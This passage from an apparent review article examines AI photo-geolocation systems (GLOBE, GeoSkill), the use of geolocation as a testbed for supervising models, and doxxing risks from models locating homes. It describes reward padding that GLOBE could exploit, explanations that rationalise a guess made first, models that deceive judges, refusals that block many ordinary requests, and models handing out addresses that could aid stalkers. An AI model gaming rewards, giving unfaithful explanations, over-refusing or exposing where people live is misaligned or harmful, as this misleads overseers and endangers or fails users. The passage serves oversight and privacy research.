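GLOBE came close to GPT-4.1, which got 53.8% of the cities right. The benefit of the visual-clue reward is less clear. It made almost no difference when added to the place reward alone, but raised city accuracy by 1.5 points when added to the place and locatability rewards.

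According to the published formula, the locatability reward should have no effect. It depends only on the photo, so every answer to that photo receives the same amount, and subtracting the average reward for the photo removes it. Yet adding it to the other two rewards raised city accuracy by 2.7 points. The program may differ from the formula. If it doesn't, training the same model twice can produce differences of that size by chance, and the 1.5 points could also be due to chance.

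Accuracy isn't the main reason to reward visible clues, though, and Li and colleagues support their claim of better-grounded reasoning with example outputs instead of a measurement. The reward checks very little. In one training example, a stadium scoreboard shows the names "Ohio State" and "Michigan", and the explanation concludes that the stadium is in Columbus, Ohio. The stored objects are "stadium", "scoreboard" and "seating", so an explanation that misread the names would still match all three. Gemini's description of a post as German in a photo from Czechia would probably pass too, since the photo did show a post.

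The formula also rewards padding. An explanation that cites one real object and one invented one scores 0.5. If it also mentions the road, the sky, some trees, a building, a car and the pavement, its score rises to 0.875, because seven of its eight objects now have a match. Because an object can match the stored explanation instead of the photo, GLOBE can also earn a reward for repeating an object that the larger models invented and the filtering missed. None of these rewards depends on whether a clue influenced the answer.

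### GeoSkill, a system that consults written rules

GeoSkill, by Yang and colleagues, gives the model rules to read without changing its weights. GPT-5.2 turned champion players' explanations into 1,080 short "skills", each with the visual clues that trigger it, a region and a confidence value based on the expert's wording. In one example, the word "likely" became a confidence of 0.93. According to the resulting skill, Cyrillic lettering and a dry steppe road are not enough to choose between Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, so the model should also look for mountains and country-specific signs or plates.

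To locate a photo, another model, Qwen3.5-122B, first describes it under fixed headings such as script, road markings and vegetation. The system retrieves skills that fit the description and arranges them from broad to narrow. Qwen must then support each main claim with a visible detail and a skill. Between rounds of testing, GPT-5.2 studies the failures, writes new skills, deletes unreliable ones and merges duplicates. After three rounds, the library held 1,425 skills. The merging was imperfect, since two published examples give the same advice about tropical lanes, one filed under banana plants and the other under palms.

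Yang and colleagues tested versions of the system on GeoRC's scenes and used its F1 score to measure agreement with the experts.

| Version | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Agreement with experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 10.9% | 24.4% | 56.9 |
| Random skills | 11.8% | 27.1% | 57.6 |
| Relevant skills, not combined | 14.6% | 30.7% | 58.4 |
| Relevant skills in random order | 15.4% | 32.1% | 59.7 |
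| Full system | 16.5% | 34.2% | 60.3 |

Skills raised the model's score by 3.4 points, from 56.9 to 60.3 for the full system. Talreja and colleagues found that the experts agreed with each other at only 56.7, so the model slightly exceeded that level even without skills. Random skills, mostly unrelated to the photo, produced a fifth of the gain. They may simply have made the explanations sound more like a GeoGuessr player's.

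The scores also seem to be on a different scale from the original ones. Yang and colleagues give GeoCLIP 48.9, higher than the 43.7 that Talreja and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, even though GeoCLIP outputs only coordinates. Presumably another program supplied its reasons. Their accuracy figures for rival systems also raise doubts. They report that GLOBE placed 19.4% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 25 km, less than half the 40.2% that its developers reported. Comparisons between versions of GeoSkill are safer than comparisons with other systems or with the experts.

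Even those may be flawed, because Yang and colleagues don't describe separating the explanations that supplied the skills from the ones used for grading. If a skill came from Diao's account of a scene and the system retrieved it for that same scene, the judge would be comparing Diao's account with a summary of it. A fair test would use new scenes and players who had contributed nothing to the library.

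The accuracy figures are better evidence that the skills have an effect. Removing them cut the share of guesses within 200 km from 34.2% to 24.4%. A change in writing style alone is unlikely to have caused that drop, though overlap between the skills and the test scenes could have inflated it. But even though the written rules affect the answers on average, a particular explanation may not name the rules and clues that decided that answer.

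The researchers' own analysis of failures suggests that the system's explanations sometimes don't reflect how it reached its answer. In one case, the system decided on Kazakhstan early and kept to it, although several of the skills it retrieved later fitted Kyrgyzstan, the correct answer. In another, it settled on the United Arab Emirates for a scene in Oman and, in the researchers' words, tended to "rationalize the initial guess". Having to cite a visible clue and a skill for every claim didn't prevent this, because neighbouring countries share many clues. Such an explanation can sound expert even though the system chose the country first. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers would have to edit the clues it cites or swap the skills behind it.

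### Is it a good test?

Cotra's post may contain the best argument against using geolocation as a test. The program AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but Cotra considers it a poor case study because wins and losses provide an exact training signal, so nobody has to judge its moves. The tasks worth studying are "fuzzy" ones, such as medical advice, for which no simple formula can identify a good answer. A photo has one correct location, and a guess's distance from it is as exact a signal as a win. A company that wanted a more accurate model would train it on coordinates and wouldn't need a layperson's opinion.

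A photo's true coordinates can be used to check a model's guess at the location, but not its explanation. As GLOBE's attempt shows, no formula can determine whether a list of clues is accurate, relevant and honest. The coordinates can, however, be used to grade the weaker judges supervising the model.

The coordinates would also remain useful after models surpass the experts. Cotra asks how anyone could tell whether a model was doing its best once it surpassed all humans at a task, since sandwiching depends on experts who are better than the model. If models overtake the last GeoGuessr champions, as Casapu expects, researchers can still use the true locations to check whether a supervisor accepted the right places, and only grading the reasons will become harder.

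Geolocation may also depend more on recognition than on argument. A champion often knows the country before thinking of a reason, and Hays believes that models do the same. If a model's explanation has little to do with how it found the place, even a careful judge may learn nothing from it about whether the place is right, and both sides in a debate would be defending their answers with reasons made up afterwards. Researchers might then learn more about geolocation than about supervision.

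Researchers could limit this by choosing scenes in which champions agree on a decisive clue, such as the signposts in Galicia, and comparing them with scenes that champions recognise but can't explain. The comparison could show whether supervision works only when there is a decisive clue. This matters because people will also want to supervise models whose best judgments don't come from steps the models can state.

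It is less clear whether the results would carry over to tasks with no known answer. A judge can check the clues in a photo one at a time, but the flaw in a research plan may lie in how its parts fit together or in what it leaves out. The models in these experiments also have no stake in the outcome. Researchers can assign a model to defend the wrong country, but that only partly imitates a system that deceives without being told to and chooses when to do it.

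A checking procedure's failure on photo location would be more informative than its success. If people using the procedure can't catch errors when the evidence is in front of them and the explanation is a few sentences long, there is little reason to trust it for checking a research plan. Success would show only that the procedure is worth testing on a harder task.

Geolocation has one advantage over the tasks in the earlier experiments because researchers don't need to handicap the judge. Bowman and colleagues made their readers weaker with a five-minute limit, and Kenton and colleagues did it by withholding a text. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between judge and model should ideally come from differences in ability, as it does when a person has never learned what Malaysian poles look like. To test whether a procedure transfers, researchers could develop it on photographs and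 then use it once, unchanged and without feedback, on a different task whose answers they had also hidden.

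## Finding people from their photos: the privacy risk and attempts to limit it

People seldom mind if a model works out where their holiday photos were taken, but they also post selfies from their doorsteps and pictures of their front gardens. A stranger who can locate one of those may learn where somebody lives. Publishing a person's private details, such as a home address, without consent is called doxxing.

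When PIGEON became widely known in December 2023, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told Brumfiel that similar technology could help stalkers, let companies track where people had travelled, and let governments check photos for visits to countries on a watchlist. People used to be able to protect themselves by removing a photo's GPS tag, but Stanley thought this might no longer work. PIGEON's developers had withheld the full model because of such concerns.

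In April 2025, ChatGPT users began uploading pictures to o3 to find out where they were taken, and the results led to warnings that a stranger could use an Instagram Story to find someone. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply, which named accessibility, research and "identifying locations in emergency response" as good uses. OpenAI added that it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information. According to heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, it also had safeguards meant to stop the models from identifying private individuals in images.

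### Photos of homes and faces

The first systematic measurements of this risk appeared the same month. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested models on the kinds of photo that could expose somebody, and later extended the study to GPT-5. They sorted photos into three levels of risk:

- **Level 1:** one recognisable person in a public place. The risk passes when the person moves on.
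- **Level 2:** a home or the area right beside it, such as a porch or fenced garden, with no recognisable person. The risk lasts because the house stays where it is.
- **Level 3:** a recognisable person at a home, which links a face to an address.

The researchers took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, from Sacramento to San Diego, and posed for more than 100 of them themselves. They left out private interiors for legal and ethical reasons. In 46 photos, the main clue to the location was a reflection, such as one in a window or the side of a car. The idea for this group came from the case of Ena Matsuoka, a Japanese singer whose stalker worked out her address from reflections in her eyes.

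Each model was asked "Where is it?" and told to answer with an address. For comparison, 268 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk also tried to locate the photos. They had less than six months' experience of geolocation but could search the internet. The main measure was the share of photos placed within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location. California's privacy law uses that distance to define "precise geolocation", but the definition covers data derived from a device, so a guess based on a photo may not qualify.

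The table shows results for seven of the 13 models, with one guess per photo. Luo and colleagues treated each census tract as a neighbourhood and each census block as a street.

| | Gave an address | Within 564 m | Right neighbourhood | Right street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 6.0% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 19.7% | 84 photos | 32 photos |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 17.4% | not given | not given |
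| o3 | 80.8% | 14.7% | 71 photos | 34 photos |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 13.8% | 64 photos | 27 photos |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 88.8% | 7.5% | 31 photos | 17 photos |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 6.0% | 29 photos | 15 photos |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% | 5.3% | 28 photos | 17 photos |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's three guesses included the right neighbourhood for 21.6% of the photos and the right street for 8.4%. These are the highest figures in the study, but a neighbourhood or street is much less precise than an address. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which can hold hundreds of homes in a Californian suburb.

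The most sensitive photos were the hardest to locate. The share of photos placed within 564 metres fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2, and by another 2.8 points from level 2 to level 3. For the reflections, the share was only 3.5%.

These rates are for single photos, though, and many people post hundreds. If Gemini had a 16.8% chance of finding the right neighbourhood from each photo (84 out of 500), and the photos were independent, it would place at least one of ten photos correctly 84% of the time. Pictures of the same house share most of their clues, so the real figure would be lower, and a stalker would still have to tell the right guess from the wrong ones. But the study assumed the searcher knew nothing about the person. Somebody who already knows which town a person lives in has a much smaller area to search.

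Eight of the 13 models placed more photos within 564 metres than the people did, although GPT-4o's lead was negligible. The best models did so about three times as often as the people. The people's 6% probably understates what a determined person can do without AI, because paid volunteers may not try as hard as a stalker would. Luo and colleagues also report a median error of 4.6 km for Gemini and 37.2 km for the people. That comparison is less fair, because it leaves out the photos for which Gemini gave no address, and the researchers removed outliers from the models' distances.

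They combined how often a model answers and how accurate it is in a score called GLARE, measured in bits:

GLARE = H + V · log₂(A / (π · d₅₀ · d))

V is the share of photos for which the model gives an address, and H, which is at most 1, measures how hard it is to predict whether the model will answer. A is the Earth's land area, 148 million square kilometres, and d₅₀ and d are the median and mean errors in kilometres. Each additional bit roughly halves the area left to search. (The published scores are multiplied by 100.) Gemini scores 0.62 + 0.845 × 19.40, or 17.0 bits, and the people score 13.1, so Gemini leaves an area about 15 times smaller.

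Both scores look impressive because they start from the whole world's land area. California covers about one part in 367 of that land, so recognising the state accounts for 8.5 bits, which anyone who knows that the person lives in California already has. On this measure, only four of the 13 models beat the people with a single guess, which seems to conflict with the researchers' statement that most of the models outperformed non-experts.

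The researchers collected explanations from o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for photos of homes that the models had placed in the right metropolitan area, then had o4-mini sort the clues cited into 102 categories. The ten most common categories included regional and architectural styles, vegetation, number plates, street signs, house numbers and municipal waste bins. As in other studies that count clues, the results show what the models mentioned, which is not necessarily what they used. They still support the researchers' conclusion that nothing in the models' design kept them from using sensitive details, because a model with such a restriction would be unlikely to cite a house number.

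### Two later reports

The campaign group Privacy International and academic researchers published *Nowhere to Hide* on 25 February 2026, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The report lists risks such as covert surveillance, doxxing, discriminatory policing and social media companies selling inferred locations. It also warns that people may become less willing to speak or protest if any photo can reveal where they were. These are reasoned predictions, not findings about what has happened.

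*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), the source of the report's measurements, tested 25 models. They did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on photos resembling social media posts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, placed 60% of those photos within 1 km, compared with 12.5% of the Im2GPS3k photos. The social media figure is about three times Gemini's 19.7% on the photos from California. Part of the gap comes from the looser standard, since a circle with a 1 km radius has about three times the area of one with a 564-metre radius. Luo and colleagues suggest another part arises because earlier collections consist mainly of landmarks and other public places. The 61% figure is therefore weak evidence of how easily a model could find somebody's house.

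McAfee's *AI Can Find Your Location 91% of the Time*, published in the summer of 2026, reported a still higher figure. Two free models run on the company's own computers, Gemma3 27B and Qwen3 VL 30B, named the right city and country for 87% and 91% of 21,236 travel photos. McAfee sells protection against scams and advertises its products in the report, so it has an interest in alarming results.

The photos came from public image collections, so the models may have trained on some of them, and many showed famous sights. On GeoRC's images of ordinary roads, the smaller Gemma 3 12B got even the country right only 64% of the time. As a check, McAfee employees tested ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot on 102 photos that had never been online. McAfee says accuracy fell, "but not by much", and gives no figure. In one example, ChatGPT correctly placed an employee's sunset photo in Hastings-on-Hudson, New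 York. McAfee doesn't say whether the employees turned off memory or used fresh accounts, so the models may have had information about roughly where they lived.

McAfee's main concern is that a scammer could use a travel photo to write a convincing message, such as a bank alert that mentions the right city. This is plausible, and the scammer would only need to know the city, but the report describes no real scam that began this way. In its survey, 22% of American respondents said they shared travel plans in real time, and a scammer who can read those plans doesn't need a model to work out where someone is.

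### How much harm is on record

None of these studies and reports documents a person who was stalked, robbed or defrauded because an AI model located a photo. The stalking of Matsuoka shows that people can do serious harm by locating pictures, but it happened in 2019, before any of these models existed.

The closest evidence concerns GeoSpy, a specialised geolocation tool from Graylark Technologies of Boston. 404 Media reported in *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops or Stalkers Can Use* that members of the public used it for months, and that some asked for help with stalking specific women. The company's founder pushed back strongly against these requests. The requests show that some people want to use geolocation for stalking, but not that anyone succeeded.

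The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because a victim may never learn how a stalker found the address, and a police report may not record it. But a stalker often has easier sources than a photo's background, including mutual friends and the victim's own posts, so there could also be few cases in which the stalker needed a model to find the victim.

Wrong answers can also do harm, because someone who acts on one could go to a stranger's home. In PetaPixel's test, ChatGPT placed five of eight photos correctly and confidently gave the wrong English city for another.

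### A test that stopped at the city

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for its first widely available GPT-4 model with image input, that geolocation could expose people who didn't want to be found. But it wrote that "in most cases" the model didn't get beyond naming the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone".

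Alan Ritter, one of the researchers behind GeoRC, told Georgia Tech that OpenAI had said geolocation wasn't a concern, and that GPT-4 Vision wasn't good at it beyond recognising a city or a famous monument. His group found otherwise. OpenAI's system card did call geolocation a privacy concern, but the disagreement about the model's ability remains. OpenAI's choice of test may partly explain it. The company measured "broad geolocation", such as naming a city, and a test of city-level accuracy can't show how often the model could have named the street.

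The phrase "in most cases" is also a poor basis for judging this risk. It would have been true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about 18 months later, which missed the neighbourhood in more than four fifths of the photos from California. But a success rate of one in six is high for a tool that strangers can use on any photo online.

People soon start using models with tools such as web search. Luo and colleagues tested o3 with and without such tools on another 50 Street View scenes from American cities, each showing a person and a private place. The model located 16% of the scenes to within 564 metres without tools and 34% with them. Those percentages represent eight and 17 scenes, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and o3 may have trained on some of the images. Still, a developer can make a model better at finding people by adding search, without improving its vision, and earlier test results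 won't reflect the change.

A developer that underestimates a skill has little reason to train refusals for it, watch for its misuse or warn users. OpenAI measured how often GPT-4V refused to identify a person and raised that rate above 98%, but the geolocation evaluations it described measured only ability. Outsiders discover an underestimated skill after release. OpenAI's announcement of o3's image reasoning didn't explicitly mention geolocation, as heise noted, but users were trying it within days. The skill predated o3. In a TechCrunch comparison relayed by TechSpot, GPT-4o gave the same answers as o3 more often than not, and faster. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the public alarm.

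### Refusals and the uses they block

Any limit on photo geolocation also affects people with good reasons to use it. Bellingcat's investigators test these models because locating a picture can expose a false claim about a war, and human rights groups do similar work with pictures of destroyed homes. The PhotoMappers volunteers locate flood and storm damage for emergency services. PIGEON's developers suggested finding damaged roads and power lines, and Brumfiel adds surveying invasive plants and locating old family snapshots.

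In the California test, the safeguards OpenAI described in April 2025 seldom stopped o3 from answering. The model gave an address for every photo in a sample of homes without people, and for 88% of the photos showing a person at home. A safeguard against naming people doesn't apply to a photo of an empty porch, and the question "Where is it?" doesn't show why someone is asking. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety filter, labelled every request safe.

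Luo and colleagues then added an instruction that described the three levels of risk and told the models to refuse such photos. The table shows the share of these photos for which each model gave an address before and after the instruction was added.

| Model | Ordinary photos | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% → 32% | 92% → 8% | 100% → 2% | 88% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 98% | 96% → 78% | 98% → 78% | 100% → 54% |
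| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% → 82% | 88% → 62% | 68% → 4% | 70% → 10% |

o3 protected the people at home completely but also stopped answering about most ordinary photos. GPT-4.1 stayed useful but still gave an address for more than half of the level 3 photos.

The rarer sensitive requests are, the more ordinary answers the instruction blocks for each sensitive one. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 photos are ordinary and 50 show a person at home. At the rates above, the instruction would block o3's answers for about 44 sensitive photos and 646 ordinary ones, or about 15 ordinary photos for each sensitive one. The ratio would be about five to one for Gemini (152 to 30) and slightly below one to one for GPT-4.1 (19 to 23). Many of the blocked answers about homes would have been wrong anyway, which reduces the benefit.

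A company's refusals also apply only to its own models. Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, did slightly better than the non-experts, and open-weight models have improved since.

### Coarser answers

A model can also answer less precisely, for example by naming the city but not the street. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V where a picture was taken, and marked how much each reply gave away. They then tested whether other models could tell when a conversation had revealed too much. Models given only instructions did as well as specially trained ones when the limit was the country or the city, but finer limits, such as the name of a particular place, seemed to require training.

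A fixed limit treats a photo of the Eiffel Tower and one of a private house the same way. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to set the limit for each photo. Human annotators assigned each photo one of three levels of detail: nothing more specific than a continent or other area larger than a country, the country or city, or the exact place. Four small open-weight models matched the annotators' choice 28% to 47% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

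The researchers found that the models' internal states, just before they began to answer, contained information about the right level of detail that their answers often did not reflect. A simple formula applied to those states predicted the annotators' choice 54% to 59% of the time. The researchers used such predictions in a method called steering, which predicts the suitable level from the internal state, then adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the state while the model writes. This pushes the answer towards more or less detail. If the prediction is the middle level, the method changes nothing.

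| Model and method | Right level | Too precise | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, unmodified | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| with a written privacy policy | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| with steering | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| with extra training | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, unmodified | 38.7% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| with a written privacy policy | 35.4% | 23.9% | 40.7% |
| with steering | 54.3% | 28.0% | 17.7% |
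| with extra training | 60.5% | 12.3% | 27.2% |

With the written policy, Llama gave vaguer answers, and they matched the annotators' choice less often than before. Extra training worked best for both models, but more than a third of the answers were still at the wrong level. Larger commercial models, which the study didn't test, might follow a policy better.

Even if a model judged pictures better, it could still reveal too much or too little, because the right answer also depends on who is asking. Chen and colleagues deliberately based the limit on what the photo shows and ignored how the user phrased the request, which is sensible because a stalker can claim to be anyone. But a rescuer with a picture of a family on the roof of a flooded house needs the exact location, and a rule that protects homes would withhold it. If the user is a violent partner looking for someone in hiding, even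 the name of the city may reveal too much.

### Restricting specialised tools

A company can limit who uses its tool instead of judging each request. Graylark closed GeoSpy to the public in January 2025, after 404 Media contacted the founder for comment. The company says it built the tool for government agencies and law enforcement, according to PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (2025). Emails obtained for 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* show that the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department have bought access for criminal investigations.

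Restricting access kept GeoSpy from the people who had asked for help with stalking, at least through an open website. But they could soon geolocate photos without it, because o3, a general-purpose model, was released three months later. Restricting access to a specialised tool works best while that tool is clearly better than general ones.

Limiting access to approved customers also leaves open how they use the tool. A critic quoted in heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* accepted that police might use such a tool on a photo that is evidence of a serious crime, but objected to using it to build a database of locations from masses of pictures. Requiring a case number for every search and keeping a log that outsiders could inspect would address that objection better than a list of approved agencies. Approval could also exclude useful people. A volunteer who locates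 flood photos or checks war footage at home may have no employer to vouch for them, while large newsrooms and police forces can easily prove who they are.

### Advice to users

McAfee advises travellers to post photos after they get home, limit who can see them, and distrust urgent messages that mention where they have been. The advice about messages applies no matter how a scammer learned the location. Posting late also makes sense for a selfie in a café, because the person has left by then, but it doesn't help with a picture of their own house.

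Stanley told Brumfiel that he doubted people could do much except be aware of what is in the background. That helps them keep a house number or street sign out of a photo. Architecture, trees and council bins are harder to avoid, and few people would think to look for the bins. Shi and colleagues propose editing the photo before sharing it, which can mislead a model but adds false details to the picture.

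Limiting the audience is probably the most effective of these measures, because strangers can't analyse photos they can't see. But it offers little protection against acquaintances and doesn't cover pictures that friends post. It also can't recover copies that strangers saved when the photos were public, which they can run through better models later.
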